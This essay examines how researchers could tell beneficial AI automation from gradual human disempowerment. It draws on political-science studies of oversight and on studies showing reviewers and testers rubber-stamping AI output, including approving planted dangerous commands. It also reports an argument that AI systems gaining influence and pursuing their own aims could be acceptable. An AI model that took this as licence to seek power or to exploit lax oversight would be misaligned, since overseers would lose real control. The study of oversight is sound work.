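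A critic could dismiss anyone's contentment in this way and then decide what they "really" want. Berlin warned about this danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a gambler whom others force to quit because they presume he wants to, whatever he says. Berlin accepted that coercion might sometimes be good for someone, but denied that the person is therefore still free.

Anyone who suspects that a person's preference is adaptive has a reason to offer that person new options and information, and then ask again. The women in Nussbaum's example changed their own minds. If the town's residents had a market for a year and still preferred the park, there would be much less reason to doubt their preference.

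### If welfare is only how life feels

On some theories of welfare, the residents of worlds A and B are equally well off as long as they want a park. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing good for any being, and good only because it is pleasant. Kraut (2024), in *Two Puzzles*, rejects hedonism because he thinks many things are good for people, but he agrees with hedonists that all such goods are part of felt experience. He thinks Aristotle moves in this direction when he remarks that a virtuous person might sleep through his entire life, and that nobody would envy such a life. The power to get a market that nobody ever wants seems similar to the sleeper's virtue, because it never affects what the residents experience.

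If welfare means getting what one wants, the residents are again equally well off, provided they want only a park. But many people also want a say in how their town is run, and in World B that desire would go unmet even if they wrongly believed they had a say.

Someone who cares only about experience could still prefer world A as insurance. If there is a 20 per cent chance that residents will stop wanting a park, world B has an 80 per cent chance of satisfying them. World A does better if fewer than 20 per cent of the residents' own choices disappoint them. A wise planner might be wrong less often than that, so whether influence is worth having as insurance depends on how well people choose compared with the planner.

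### Could peaceful disempowerment be a good thing?

When Kulveit announced the paper he wrote with colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett, now at Mechanize, replied that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution. Few people regret this, he argued, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. He suggested that humans could likewise trade peacefully with AI systems that had different goals. Those systems might deserve moral consideration, and he thinks they should be free to pursue their own aims, as children are when they grow up.

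Ian Turner, another forum user, asked what people would have to trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would still have property, which the law would protect. He pointed out that any individual today is helpless against the rest of society but doesn't live in fear of it. Turner doubted that human laws could bind superintelligent AIs, just as chimpanzees could not have made laws to keep humans out of their forests. He also expected AIs to earn higher returns on capital than people and eventually to own nearly all capital.

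Barnett and Turner could both be right for a long time. Suppose people begin with 90 per cent of all capital and earn 3 per cent a year, while AIs begin with the rest and earn 6 per cent, and both reinvest all their returns. After a century, people are 19 times richer but own only 34 per cent of all capital. Barnett would point to the growth in people's wealth, and Turner to the fall in their share.

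Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as a warning. He told 80,000 Hours that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer. He also answered the moral argument, without naming Barnett. If a future without human control really would be best, people who kept control could choose it, so he would "let ourselves decide" rather than leave it to competition. He thinks that once people have lost power, a future they would endorse is unlikely to come about by accident.

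This is a strong reply to anyone who would hand over control and hope for the best. It is weaker against Barnett, because if AIs have interests that matter, "ourselves" already leaves out some of those with a stake in the decision. Wiblin raised the possibility of humans using AIs for their own purposes forever and ignoring the AIs' welfare. Duvenaud responded that AIs competing with one another might treat the AIs they create just as badly.

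Duvenaud expects a good future to involve handing most decisions to AIs, provided that people would approve if the AIs ever asked. An essay in Forethought's newsletter similarly argues that people should worry mainly about the wrong kind of handoff. But world B's residents would approve of their park too, so Duvenaud's condition should also require that disapproval would have changed the result.

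### Evidence has to come from a change

These moral views don't change how strongly the evidence favors disempowerment over beneficial automation. Barnett and Duvenaud could agree about whether people had lost their influence and still disagree about whether to regret it.

As long as the residents keep wanting a park, measuring their satisfaction cannot show whether they live in world A or world B. If their wants have a 10 per cent chance of changing each year, there is a 59 per cent chance that they will not change in five years, and someone who only watched during that time would be no closer to telling the worlds apart. Comparing many towns would be quicker, because people in some of them would already want markets or homes for reasons unconnected with the planner.

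Residents could also try to reverse the decision by asking the planner to replace the park with a market. The request might fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of money, so suppose it fails with probability 0.9 in world B and 0.1 in world A. A refusal would then favour world B by 9 to 1, and a new market would favour world A by the same ratio. However, the friendly company in world C would also build the market. To tell world C from world A, residents would have to ask for something the company would rather refuse, such as handing the planning to a rival.

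## How have social scientists told control from its appearance?

The residents of worlds A and C could both go for years without disagreeing with the planner, though only world A's residents controlled it. Political scientists faced the same difficulty long before AI. Congress rarely punished federal agencies, poor families in a mining valley rarely protested against the company that owned their land, and citizens of rich oil states rarely overthrew their rulers. In each case, either control or a lack of it could explain why there was so little open conflict.

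### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress passes broad laws and leaves agencies to settle the details. In the 1970s it held few hearings on their work, and many observers concluded that the agencies had escaped control. But in 1982, Weingast and Moran pointed out in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that effective control would look much the same. Committees could reward agencies through budgets and appointments, and save hearings and investigations for those that misbehaved. If agencies expected punishment, they would behave, and Congress would seldom have to act.

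Some made-up figures show how similar the two situations could look:

| | Agencies obey in anticipation | Congress has abdicated |
|---|---|---|
| Agency decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decisions Congress dislikes | 20 | 400 |
| Share of those that Congress punishes | 90% | 5% |
| Punishments | 18 | 20 |

A researcher would learn almost nothing from counting punishments. The share of unwelcome decisions that Congress punished would be far more informative, but calculating it requires knowing which decisions Congress disliked.

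In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chose different cases when the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it changed. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. They measured the preferences with senators' ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of senators' votes on FTC matters.

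Between 1964 and 1976, the more liberal the subcommittee's rating, the larger the share of cases the commission brought under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer credit law, and the smaller the share it brought under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

In 1979, Congress attacked the Federal Trade Commission, which had been trying to restrict advertising aimed at children and investigating used-car dealers, undertakers and others. Senator John Durkin described the hearings and planned sanctions as "shock therapy for bureaucrats". Weingast and Moran argued that the subcommittee overseeing the commission had changed, rather than the commission itself. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. As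 late as 1977, Congress had been scolding the commission for moving too slowly. On their reading, the commission was obeying Congress, but it looked rebellious for two years because it was still finishing the work its former overseers had wanted.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this story suggests because it stops in 1976, just before the subcommittee's views changed most. Critics also doubted that the subcommittee was the cause. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, in a letter printed in Regulation's *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*, noted that the subcommittee's turnover coincided with better business lobbying and growing public doubt about regulation. In another letter, the law professor Paul Chassy attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases to a chairman's departure, and the fall in consumer cases to the commission's new practice of writing general rules. Weingast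 and Moran replied that the commission's internal workings could not explain why its mix of cases changed from year to year along with the subcommittee.

To put numbers on Katzmann's objection, suppose a matching change in cases would follow a large change in the subcommittee's views with a probability of 0.7 if Congress controlled the agency and 0.2 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 3.5 in favour of control. If a swing in public opinion could move senators and regulators together, the probability without control might be 0.5, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. The economist who studied wild berries could use rainfall because it didn't affect buyers. An election is less reliable because the public mood that changes a committee may also change the agency.

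The political scientist Terry Moe criticized the study in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes with a warning about their accuracy, he thought Weingast and Moran had overlooked President Nixon's role. After a critical report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who cleared out political appointees and made the FTC an activist agency. Moe also argued that the theory showed how Congress could control an agency, but not that it did. Agencies answer to the White House, both chambers and their own internal factions. Cutting a budget is also an odd way to punish an agency for enforcing a law too little.

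Moe thought the statistical results were spurious. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, another set of student notes, also describes serious problems with the study's 1983 statistics, which Weingast and Moran later reworked with Randall Calvert. The study therefore makes complete independence from Congress less likely, but it doesn't show that Congress was in charge.

### Waiting for complaints

In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered another explanation for the lack of hearings. Congress could look for trouble itself, like police on patrol, or wait for citizens and interest groups to raise the alarm. Magazinnik explains in the lecture slides *The Bureaucracy* that members seeking re-election would prefer to wait, because other people then do the monitoring and members can claim credit for fixing problems that voters care about.

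McCubbins adds in *Abdication or Delegation?* that American law helps people raise the alarm. Since 1946, agencies have had to announce what they are considering, invite comments and link their decisions to the evidence. A company that dislikes a proposed rule can alert its senator before the rule takes effect.

Silence therefore suggests control only if the people affected would notice a problem and complain, and if Congress could act on it. McCubbins acknowledges difficulties with both conditions. Members of Congress lose little politically by ignoring scattered groups that never take part. And to overturn a decision, Congress usually needs both chambers and the president to agree, so an agency can protect itself by pleasing any one of the three. Feinstein is more optimistic in *Congress in the Administrative State*, arguing that hearings have a sizeable effect because agencies fear the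 legislation that might follow.

Scholars had often relied on assumptions to decide whether legislators controlled the officials they delegated to. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe two such groups in *Learning from Oversight*. One assumed that expert officials would mislead legislators, and so equated delegation with giving up control. The other assumed that oversight would prevent this.

Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (2003), add a possibility that both groups missed. Congress may give way because reversing what the executive has done would be too hard, even though it neither directed the executive nor willingly handed over its power. Their test is counterfactual, like the test of influence in the town. The executive has some power if the president or an agency took an action that Congress had not prompted, and a change would not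 have happened as it did without that action.

They apply this reasoning to free rural mail delivery. In closely contested districts after 1900, Republicans received 11 times as many delivery routes as Democrats. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald had taken this as decisive evidence that Congress was in charge. But the Post Office, part of the executive branch, assigned the routes, and the Republican presidents of the time also wanted a Republican House. Because presidents and House Republicans shared this goal, the pattern couldn't show which of them controlled the assignments. A dispute between them over where to send the mail would have been much more informative.

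AI differs from federal agencies in ways that matter here. Officials obey in anticipation partly to keep their budgets and careers. An AI system has no career to protect, so its obedience would depend on how developers trained it and who could retrain it. The FTC also had few ways to change what senators wanted, whereas AI systems may advise voters and politicians every day. And people are least likely to complain when they don't know that anything is wrong. The Claude users who came to believe false stories often still approved of the conversations.

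### People who do not protest

Political scientists who study power in cities had a similar argument. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl examined disputes in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who got their way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method missed issues that powerful people kept from coming up for a decision. They described a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting. If he then stays silent, perhaps because he fears seeming disloyal or expects to lose, the minutes will record no dispute.

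In *Power* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that people can also exercise power by shaping what others want, so that no grievance forms. He called this the third dimension of power, after winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda. It closely resembles the masked version of disempowerment, and critics of that version raise much the same objection that Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, raised to studying hidden power. If a town's residents have never demanded an opera house, somebody may have suppressed the demand, or the residents may not care for opera. Since infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, a researcher who assumes suppression could find hidden power anywhere.

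Matthew Crenson found a partial answer in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both with filthy air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Gary depended heavily on U.S. Steel, which had built the city and mostly stayed out of the debate. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue.

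The comparison gives a reason to investigate inaction on clean air rather than on opera, since a neighboring city with the same problem had acted. It doesn't prove that the company caused the delay, because the cities also differed in other ways. But researchers can test that explanation by comparing more cities, and Crenson surveyed dozens.

Gaventa (1982), in *Power and Powerlessness*, studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. Most residents were poor, yet they rarely challenged the London-based company that owned most of the valley's rich land. They might have accepted the arrangement, feared losing their homes and jobs, or given up after earlier defeats. Gaventa reconstructed those defeats, then looked at what happened when protest became less dangerous or more likely to succeed. In the early 1970s, with new community organisations and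 help from outsiders, residents began to fight strip mining and the company's low property taxes.

Suppose people in such circumstances would protest with probability 0.6 if their earlier quiet hid a grievance, and 0.2 if they had been content. A protest would then favour a hidden grievance by 3 to 1. The main objection is that outside organisers may have persuaded people to resent something they had previously accepted. Private letters or anonymous interviews from before the organisers arrived would help to answer this, because if residents had already complained about taxes among themselves, the organisers could not have invented the grievance.

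Some people may also seem silent because observers are looking elsewhere. In a later article, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2019) argues that commentators preoccupied with support for Donald Trump in rural Appalachia have overlooked widespread resistance there, past and present.

*Power and Just Transitions* (Gaventa and Schwartzman, 2026) follows the same valley through the decline of coal. This later period is a closer parallel to automation but is harder to interpret. When mines close, miners no longer have to fear being sacked for speaking out, but they can't strike either. If they stay quiet afterwards, it could be because they are satisfied or because they have no labour left to withhold.

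Gaventa also had advantages that a researcher studying AI might lack. The valley had a landowner people could name, a history of open conflict, and neighbours who lived under different arrangements. People who had grown up with AI managing most public services might not remember any alternative. Switching the systems off for a week would be a poor test of whether they wanted more say in how the services worked, since losing the services would anger them either way.

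### Comfort without much say

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources other than its citizens' work, usually oil. Its government can provide public jobs and cheap fuel while taxing people very little, so it has less need to bargain with them. Evidence that this weakens democracy would support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that a government treats its people as partners when it depends on them.

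In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some evidence for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduced pressure for a say in government, oil money paid for security forces, and growth from oil did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that often go with demands for democracy. Only the first resembles the picture of contented citizens, since people who stay quiet because they fear the police may not be content.

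Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. A badly governed country that never developed other industries will depend heavily on even a modest oil field. Comparing it with a rich democracy could make oil look like the cause of its bad government. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. Growing reliance on oil and other resources did not generally make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

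Comparing a country only with its own past can miss the harm oil does. Suppose a country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy before it finds oil and still scores 2 forty years later. If similar neighbours without oil rose from 2 to 6 in the same period, oil may have kept it from gaining those four points. Haber and Menaldo recognised this and also compared oil countries with others in their regions, but they still found no general harm.

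In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data. They argued that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. Treating the later years separately, they found that oil did make it harder for autocracies to become democracies. In the same year, Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* combined the results of many studies and found a negative relationship between oil and democracy overall, though it differed between regions. So oil has probably helped autocratic governments survive since the 1970s. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is weaker, and Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one.

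Researchers on both sides could have this argument only because they measured democracy separately from prosperity. Their democracy scores depend on how rulers gain office and what limits their power, not on how well people live. Qatar and Norway are both rich, but Norway scores far higher. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines income, health and schooling, and it puts both countries in its top group despite their political differences.

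Even a good democracy score is only an approximate measure of influence. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and other benefits. He seems to have been responding to what his subjects might do, much as an agency responds to what Congress might do. A single score for the whole country would not show that Saudis had some influence over how much money they received but very little over who governed them.

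The comparison with AI is loose in other ways too. Oil income usually goes straight to the state, while AI profits go first to private companies and their investors. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and often large numbers of foreign workers, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone. Most of them also had no strong democracy when the oil income began. AI is spreading through countries where voters already have rights, parties and courts, so Norway is a fairer comparison than Qatar for some of them.

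### Four methods for studying AI

Suppose a city hires a company whose AI system plans all the bus routes, and passengers rarely complain. The earlier research suggests four ways to find out whether passengers have any influence over the routes.

One method is to follow a change in preferences, as Weingast and Moran did. If the local hospital moved its evening clinics to the morning, many passengers would want earlier buses, and the bus company would not have caused that change. Researchers could record how much the timetable changed and how quickly. They would need to allow for delay, since the FTC looked disobedient while it was finishing old cases. They should also check districts whose patients use another hospital, in case the company was already adding morning buses everywhere.

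Researchers can also study conflicts of interest. If the morning buses that passengers wanted were also more profitable, their introduction would reveal little about passengers' influence, as with the rural mail routes. Researchers would learn more if passengers wanted a late-night service that the city could afford but that reduced the company's profits. If the company repeatedly found reasons not to provide it, passengers would probably have less influence than their usual satisfaction suggested.

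The Appalachian research suggests looking at places where constraints loosen. For example, city councillors might avoid criticising the company because only it holds the passenger data needed to run the buses. If a new law gave the city a copy, councillors could threaten to hire another company. A sudden rise in their demands would suggest that they had been holding back. It would help to interview them confidentially before the law passed, so that nobody could dismiss their complaints as a product of the later campaign.

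Finally, researchers should measure influence separately from welfare. Suppose satisfaction with the buses rises from 60 to 90 per cent over five years, while the share of the council's requests that the system carries out falls from 80 to 50 per cent. An index averaging the two would be 70 at both the start and the end, hiding the change. The share might have fallen only because the council began to ask for more difficult things. Researchers could check this by including a few standard requests of similar cost each year.

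These methods work best together. A request is much better evidence when passengers make it for outside reasons, the company would rather refuse it, and the city can clearly afford it than when only one of these is true. Later research could apply the same reasoning to how often staff overrule an AI system, or to whether national policy still follows changes in what voters want.

Timing may be the greatest difficulty. Crenson could compare neighbouring cities, and Ross could compare countries with and without oil. If most cities adopted similar AI systems within a few years, researchers would soon have few places without them left to study. They could still compare each city with its own past if somebody had recorded what residents asked for and what they got before the systems arrived.

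## What would tests of oversight and skill show?

Besides recording what residents ask for, a city could record how often its staff overrule the AI system. In his interview for RAND, Boudreaux lists this among the trends to watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. But a low override rate could mean either that the system makes few mistakes or that staff approve its proposals without checking them.

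Suppose an AI system proposes decisions on 1,000 welfare claims in each of two offices. Auditors secretly plant 20 serious errors in each set, such as refusing someone who plainly qualifies. Staff in each office override 20 proposals, or 2 per cent. Those overrides catch 18 of the planted errors in the north office but only three in the south office.

The two offices have the same override rate, but their catch rates distinguish them almost completely. If attentive staff catch each planted error with probability 0.8, rubber-stamping staff catch each with probability 0.15, and the catches are independent, the south office's result favours rubber-stamping by more than 300 million to 1. But real errors resemble one another, so staff who miss one will often miss the next. Even if the 20 errors carried only as much information as four independent ones, the ratio would be about 50 to 1.

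Failing such a test is strong evidence about one office but much weaker evidence of gradual disempowerment, because some people rubber-stamp under the benign account too. If half of all offices rubber-stamped under the disempowerment account and a quarter under the benign one, a failure in one randomly chosen office would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of disempowerment. Seven failures in ten randomly chosen offices would raise the ratio to 38. But if 40 per cent of offices rubber-stamped under the benign account, the same seven failures would give a ratio of only 2.8. Researchers would therefore learn more by also testing offices that don't use AI, to find out how much rubber-stamping is normal.

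### Less review, with no visible harm

A software company has come close to running this example without the planted errors. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate, in which AI raised each developer's output by about 46 per cent.

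Human review didn't keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Yet the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent.

The percentages alone don't show the full change in attention, because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. People were therefore doing more careful reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests that nobody commented on had quadrupled, from 61 to 245.

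The company would have had much the same results if AI and automated reviewers had become good enough to need less checking, but it could also have had them if developers were letting through faults that would take years to surface. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and poor maintainability, and that the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reversals. The results are therefore about as likely under disempowerment as under the benign account, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.1.

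Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from humans. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) find fewer human comments per line of code in leading AI projects as output grows. A longer change can draw more comments in total but fewer per line.

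### Planted errors

If automation is beneficial, people should keep catching serious errors in the decisions they care about, though they may stop checking trivial ones. If it is disempowering them, they should catch a shrinking share of errors even in important decisions, because competitors save time by skipping careful checks.

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with Claude Code, its programming agent, which used to ask permission by default before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent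 of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But its figures from real use suggest something similar, since users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. They reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, however, which suggests that they save their attention for larger choices. Routine approval also need not mean a wider loss of control, as with cookie notices. The testers' failure to catch dangerous commands is perhaps 1.2 times as likely under the disempowerment account as under the benign one.

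Wrong advice can also mislead doctors, who have more at stake. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms and gave them deliberately wrong AI suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. The wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Explaining the AI's conclusions to doctors may not solve the problem. In another experiment, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

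Other studies found much smaller figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts replaced a correct judgement about a tissue sample with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made a diagnosis worse by adopting wrong AI output in only 0.2 per cent of assisted observations.

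But these percentages are shares of all assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases, doctors who accept everything it proposes can't make more than 0.2 per cent of diagnoses worse. A low figure is reassuring about patient safety, but like a low override rate, it doesn't show whether the doctors were checking. To find that out, researchers need to know what share of the wrong suggestions doctors accepted.

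Counting the errors people catch isn't enough to test oversight either, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. Some overrides do harm. In two of the randomised trials that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors working with AI didn't reliably do better than the AI alone. A fair test would therefore also count how many sound proposals people reject. It would use only errors that comparable staff can recognise when they have plenty of time.

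A comment under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that planting errors mostly tests for failures somebody has already thought of, and can miss cases where an institution discourages people from acting on what they notice. A nurse might see that a dosage is wrong but fear the legal consequences of overruling the system. Auditors should therefore check both whether the nurse reports the error and whether the hospital changes the dosage.

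### When experienced users step in

If automation is beneficial, people who have used an AI system for months should know better than beginners when to stop it. They would delegate more but still intervene where the system tends to go wrong. People who are being disempowered would gradually stop intervening, including when the work still contained serious mistakes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

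Some interruptions have little to do with control. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, but only 32 per cent of interruptions were for this reason. If that share held for experienced users, they would be giving context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns. In 17 per cent of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Humans were also involved in a smaller share of agents' actions on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on simple ones (87 per cent).

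Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert about 12. The results suggest that delegation alone is a poor measure of lost influence, because experts delegated more but their sessions ended in verified success about twice as often. Novices were also far more likely to give up when something went wrong.

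These results are perhaps 0.8 times as likely under the disempowerment account as under the benign one. They are only weak evidence because Claude graded the sessions and because it is hard to tell who made a decision. For example, about a third of the times Claude stops to ask a question, it is offering a choice between approaches, so the user makes a planning decision but from options Claude chose.

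Researchers could learn more by following the same users over time on the same kind of task. If interventions and errors fell together, people would be responding to a better system. If interventions kept falling while errors stayed as common, that would be evidence for disempowerment.

### Taking the AI away

A period without AI shows whether people could still do the work themselves. Under the disempowerment account, they should become less able to, because employers have little reason to pay for skills that are rarely used. The benign account allows some decline, but people should keep, or be able to regain, the skills they need to supervise the system.

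Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The ASCO Post reports that the 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

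The researchers didn't choose at random which doctors would be exposed to AI, so something else that changed that winter may have contributed. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall in detection. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts, and that some other measures didn't fall. For example, doctors found cancer in 0.8 per cent of patients before and 1.2 per cent afterwards. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the fall in detection surprised him, and he suggested over-reliance on AI as one cause.

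AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial, published by Anthropic in January 2026, in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, those with AI help scored 17 percentage points lower than those without it on a quiz immediately afterwards. They also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The few who asked the AI for explanations did much better than the few who handed it most of the work.

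*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with. Even so, their scores with AI had overstated what they could do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, makes the related point that two programmers can produce the same work with AI when only one has learned from it, and that contests where AI is forbidden help to tell them apart.

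The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI reliably improves what people do with its help, but that its effects on what they can do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The outcome seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Together these studies favour disempowerment over beneficial automation by perhaps 1.1 to 1, because they show that people can lose skills but not that they lose the skills that matter for control.

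### When is lost skill harmless?

People can lose a skill without losing influence. A sailor who relies on GPS and no longer knows how to navigate by the stars can still choose where to go, and usually notices if the GPS shows the boat well inland. Most people no longer know how to shoe a horse either. A test that treated every lost skill as lost influence would show disempowerment throughout the history of technology.

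When people lose a skill, they also lose influence if they needed that skill to recognise bad results or take the work back. An accountant who can no longer add long columns quickly can still see that a company's profits don't match its bank balance. But if she forgets what profits are, she can't tell whether the software is following her instructions. The doctors in Poland are a less clear case. If AI were always available and found more adenomas than they did, patients might be better off even as the doctors got worse at finding adenomas without it. But the doctors would also get worse at noticing what the AI missed.

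How long a skill takes to relearn also matters. A town whose bus planners have forgotten how to draw up a timetable might train new ones in a few months. Training a surgeon takes many years and requires experienced surgeons to teach. Researchers should therefore give particular attention to skills that are slow to recover and that people need for checking the AI, and compare them with other skills in the same workplace. If employers let only the unneeded skills decline, that would fit the benign account well.

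### Can people predict what the system will do?

Researchers could test how well staff can predict a system's behaviour by asking them what would happen if they told the welfare system to give more weight to disability. They could then make the change on past claims and compare the results with the predictions. Staff should get the main effects right if the benign account is correct, and are more likely to have to ask the AI if the disempowerment account is correct.

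The test needs a sensible baseline. If the system approves 90 per cent of claims, someone who always predicts approval will be right 90 per cent of the time without understanding how it decides. To avoid this, researchers could use equal numbers of approvals and refusals, or change one detail of a claim and ask whether the decision will change.

Good predictions don't guarantee influence. The residents of world B could predict their planner perfectly, because it always builds a park. Poor predictions can also be harmless, as when a chess player asks a much stronger program to win for her and can't foresee its moves. The test is most useful when its questions are about outcomes people care about and instructions they can actually give.

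There seems to be little published data on this, but the problem has already come up in AI research. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help. The team would together need to thoroughly understand the work's design and behavior, but they wouldn't have to explain the AI model's inner workings better than the rest of the industry can. If the team failed, anything that depended on that piece of work would stop until they could explain it.

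Such an audit could improve the understanding it is meant to measure. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully. To learn what normally happens, researchers should therefore also test teams that don't expect an audit.

### RAND's model of collective decisions

Individual reviewers may be alert and still have little say in what their organisation does. Moon and Boudreaux's model of groups draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice when they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs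 to them.

They describe three ways for AI to reduce human agency. Organisations can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a part in making them, or let AI systems control which options reach the people who decide. A committee that votes by majority shows how each would affect the count:

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|
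| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Five people, with an AI system choosing the options | 10 | 3 | 10 |

When two AI systems join three people, only one of the ten minimal coalitions consists entirely of people, although the AI systems can't win without a human vote. When three AI systems join two people, the AI systems can decide everything without a human vote. In the last row, the AI has no vote, so counting votes would miss its influence. To measure agenda control, researchers would have to examine the options that never reached the committee. They could give an independent group the same problem and see whether it came up with good proposals that the AI had left out.

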